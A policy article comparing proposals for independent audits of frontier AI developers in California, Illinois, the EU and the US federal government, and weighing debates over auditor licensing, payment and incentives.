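On September 18, Newsom asked four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to suggest stronger laws. Among other things, they were to consider whether the biggest developers should have an IVO on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Newsom released their recommendations on November 18.

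California should adopt the proposals described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) to set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use. These would fill the largest gaps in SB 813, which neither sets a safety standard of its own nor requires companies to be assessed.

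Some experts want California to license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and to revoke the licences of those that aren't independent or expert enough, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work would continue.

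Having the state assign assessors would relieve much of that pressure, but a developer could still answer questions slowly or provide as little evidence as possible. The state would also need to give assessors a legal right of access and someone to call when a developer refused.

Another recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to the cost of a $1 million review. That is a small sum for a large AI company, but it would make more thorough reviews slightly more expensive. The state could instead use the money to repeat a random sample of assessments.

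None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but he didn't mention licensing in the promise quoted by CalMatters. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

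### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois has taken almost the opposite approach from California. SB 315 requires audits but doesn't accredit the auditors. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

The yearly audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties. A developer could therefore pass every year with a framework that promised safeguards only if a model gave "serious help" with biological weapons, without defining the phrase.

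SB 315 gives the auditor a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. A voluntary agreement between an assessor and a developer doesn't offer the same kind of protection, because the developer can decline to renew it. SB 315 also requires the auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign the results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

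The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report. The developer publishes a high-level summary for the public. The developer might truthfully write that the auditor found "two deviations, both since corrected" without mentioning that one was a missing biological weapons test. The attorney general could compare the summary with the report, but would need time and expertise to recognize which omissions mattered.

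The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but there are no agreed equivalents for AI safety. Without a licensing system, a developer could hire a firm that had never examined an AI model, as long as the firm could claim to follow best practices.

Illinois requires developers to hire outside assessors but has no body to accredit them. Its system and California's could support each other if developers in Illinois hired independent verification organizations (IVOs) approved by California, which has an accreditor but doesn't require developers to use one of these organizations. Illinois could encourage this by accepting California's designation as evidence of competence, but it would then depend on a California agency to keep its criteria strict.

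A legal duty can also change how companies treat an audit. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong requirements can prevent developers from testing models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Both effects are plausible. A voluntary system covers only willing companies, so it may miss the ones that most need checking.

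### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act but has to find another way to show that it does.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories must test these models themselves and also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It is also excused if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

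The EU counts an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. SB 813 uses very similar language but leaves out financial dependence, so the EU's definition is stricter as written. It is unclear, though, how much of its income an evaluator can get from one developer before it counts as dependent. The workshop that the EU's AI Office announced in June was meant to help settle questions like this.

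The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators, but developers can make the shortage worse by offering terms that a careful evaluator would refuse. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

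Suppose a developer advertises for someone to test a new model for biological weapons risks within four days, and every qualified evaluator declines. The developer could say that it had searched and found nobody. The AI Office should therefore ask whether the developer advertised, what terms it offered, and why evaluators declined.

The code's requirement also covers testing the model but not checking the developer's conduct. An outside evaluator could therefore do everything the code requires without learning that the developer had ignored its own safety framework.

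### The White House accord and bills in Congress

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord and pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Such an accord can embarrass a company that has no outside assessor, but it gives assessors no legal right of access to the company.

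The FRONTIER Act, a bill still before Congress, would add testing requirements for AI models to federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supports it, and in September the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote.

Obernolte had already set out a detailed plan for licensing assessors in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft he released with the Democrat Lori Trahan. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. The center would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general and suspend or revoke an IVO's licence.

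The draft asks IVOs to judge both whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. This makes the draft the most complete of the schemes. An IVO could tell the center that the phrase "serious help" was too vague, even if the developer had done everything it promised.

But the developer would still choose which IVO to hire, and the center's public reports would only summarise findings across the industry. If two of nine developers had inadequate frameworks, customers might learn the number but not the names, and the careful companies would then share the blame.

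In June 2026, Anthropic published a plan for a law that would require large developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. The evaluator couldn't reveal confidential information, but the developer generally couldn't otherwise restrict what the evaluator published. Anthropic also suggests that governments explore licensing evaluators, and pay them directly or through pooled funds.

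This resembles the outside review that Anthropic already promises for some of its own reports, so the company would have to change less than its competitors would. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to favour the plan, but the right to publish would be valuable regardless of who proposed it.

### The case for a market of verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes partly from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of California's four experts, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2023 they proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Governments would decide the outcomes they wanted, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them.

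They argued that legislators and agencies lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI. For example, a legislature can decide that no company should release a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon, but it can't easily decide how to test whether a model would. One private regulator might run laboratory trials with volunteers, while another might have experts question the model. The government could then compare their results and take away the licence of any regulator whose method kept missing dangerous models.

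Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, has argued for a similar system. He says that licensed verifiers could "insulate the facts" from governments' political decisions. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. SB 813 grew out of Fathom's campaign but gives developers much less protection, since an audit counts only as evidence in court.

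Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI, argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a market would give verifiers the wrong incentives. He expects verifiers to enforce the government's minimum rules while competing on speed and price, because developers pay them. His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which also had official recognition.

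Speed may matter even more than price when a developer chooses a verifier. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million a week from a model but can't release it until a verifier approves it. One verifier charges $2 million and takes eight weeks, and another charges $1 million and takes two. Choosing the faster one saves the developer $1 million in fees and gives it six more weeks of sales, worth $120 million. Fixing all verifiers' fees would barely change this choice. Setting a minimum length for reviews would change it more, because no verifier could win business by promising to finish sooner. Developers have less reason to favor fast verifiers for yearly audits like those in Illinois, which don't hold up a release.

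Scholl adds that customers may not push for strict verifiers. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building. But a company buying access to an AI model may see light oversight as a sign that the developer focuses on useful features.

### Whether licences and lotteries would help

Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a government licence would deter bad verifiers. Penalties for the rating agencies came late and never threatened their survival, and the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. He also says that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. Governments could avoid revoking AI assessors' licences for the same reason.

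Smaller penalties could make a regulator's threat to punish an assessor more believable. A regulator that would never close METR, for example, might be willing to suspend it from one kind of assessment for six months or require a second assessor to sign its reports. SB 813 lets the agency suspend a designation as well as end it.

Scholl accepts that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. If every verifier gets the same share of the work, none gains by inventing a better method.

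This objection applies to a simple lottery, but the authority could itself reward good work. It might give more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up when someone else repeated their tests, or pay for research into new methods. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the authority rather than the developers. The system would depend heavily on the authority's ability to recognise good work, which is the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack.

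The California report that Hadfield advised on recommends that the state consider such assignments. If California adopted them, it would keep the licensed private verifiers from her 2023 proposal but give up much of the market competition between them.

Some critics would rather change who pays assessors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. In a September letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested giving several evaluation groups the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Comparing the groups' verdicts could expose a lenient group, but using several groups would be expensive in a field with so few experts, so an authority might reserve this approach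 for the most dangerous models.

Scholl also rejects Freedman's hope of keeping facts apart from politics. He points out that vaccines are safe, but people still fight over them. He is right that a verifier's report won't end arguments about how much risk is acceptable, a question every adequacy review involves. A compliance review leaves less to argue about. If an assessor checks the logs and finds that a developer never ran a biological weapons test, people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the test was hard enough.
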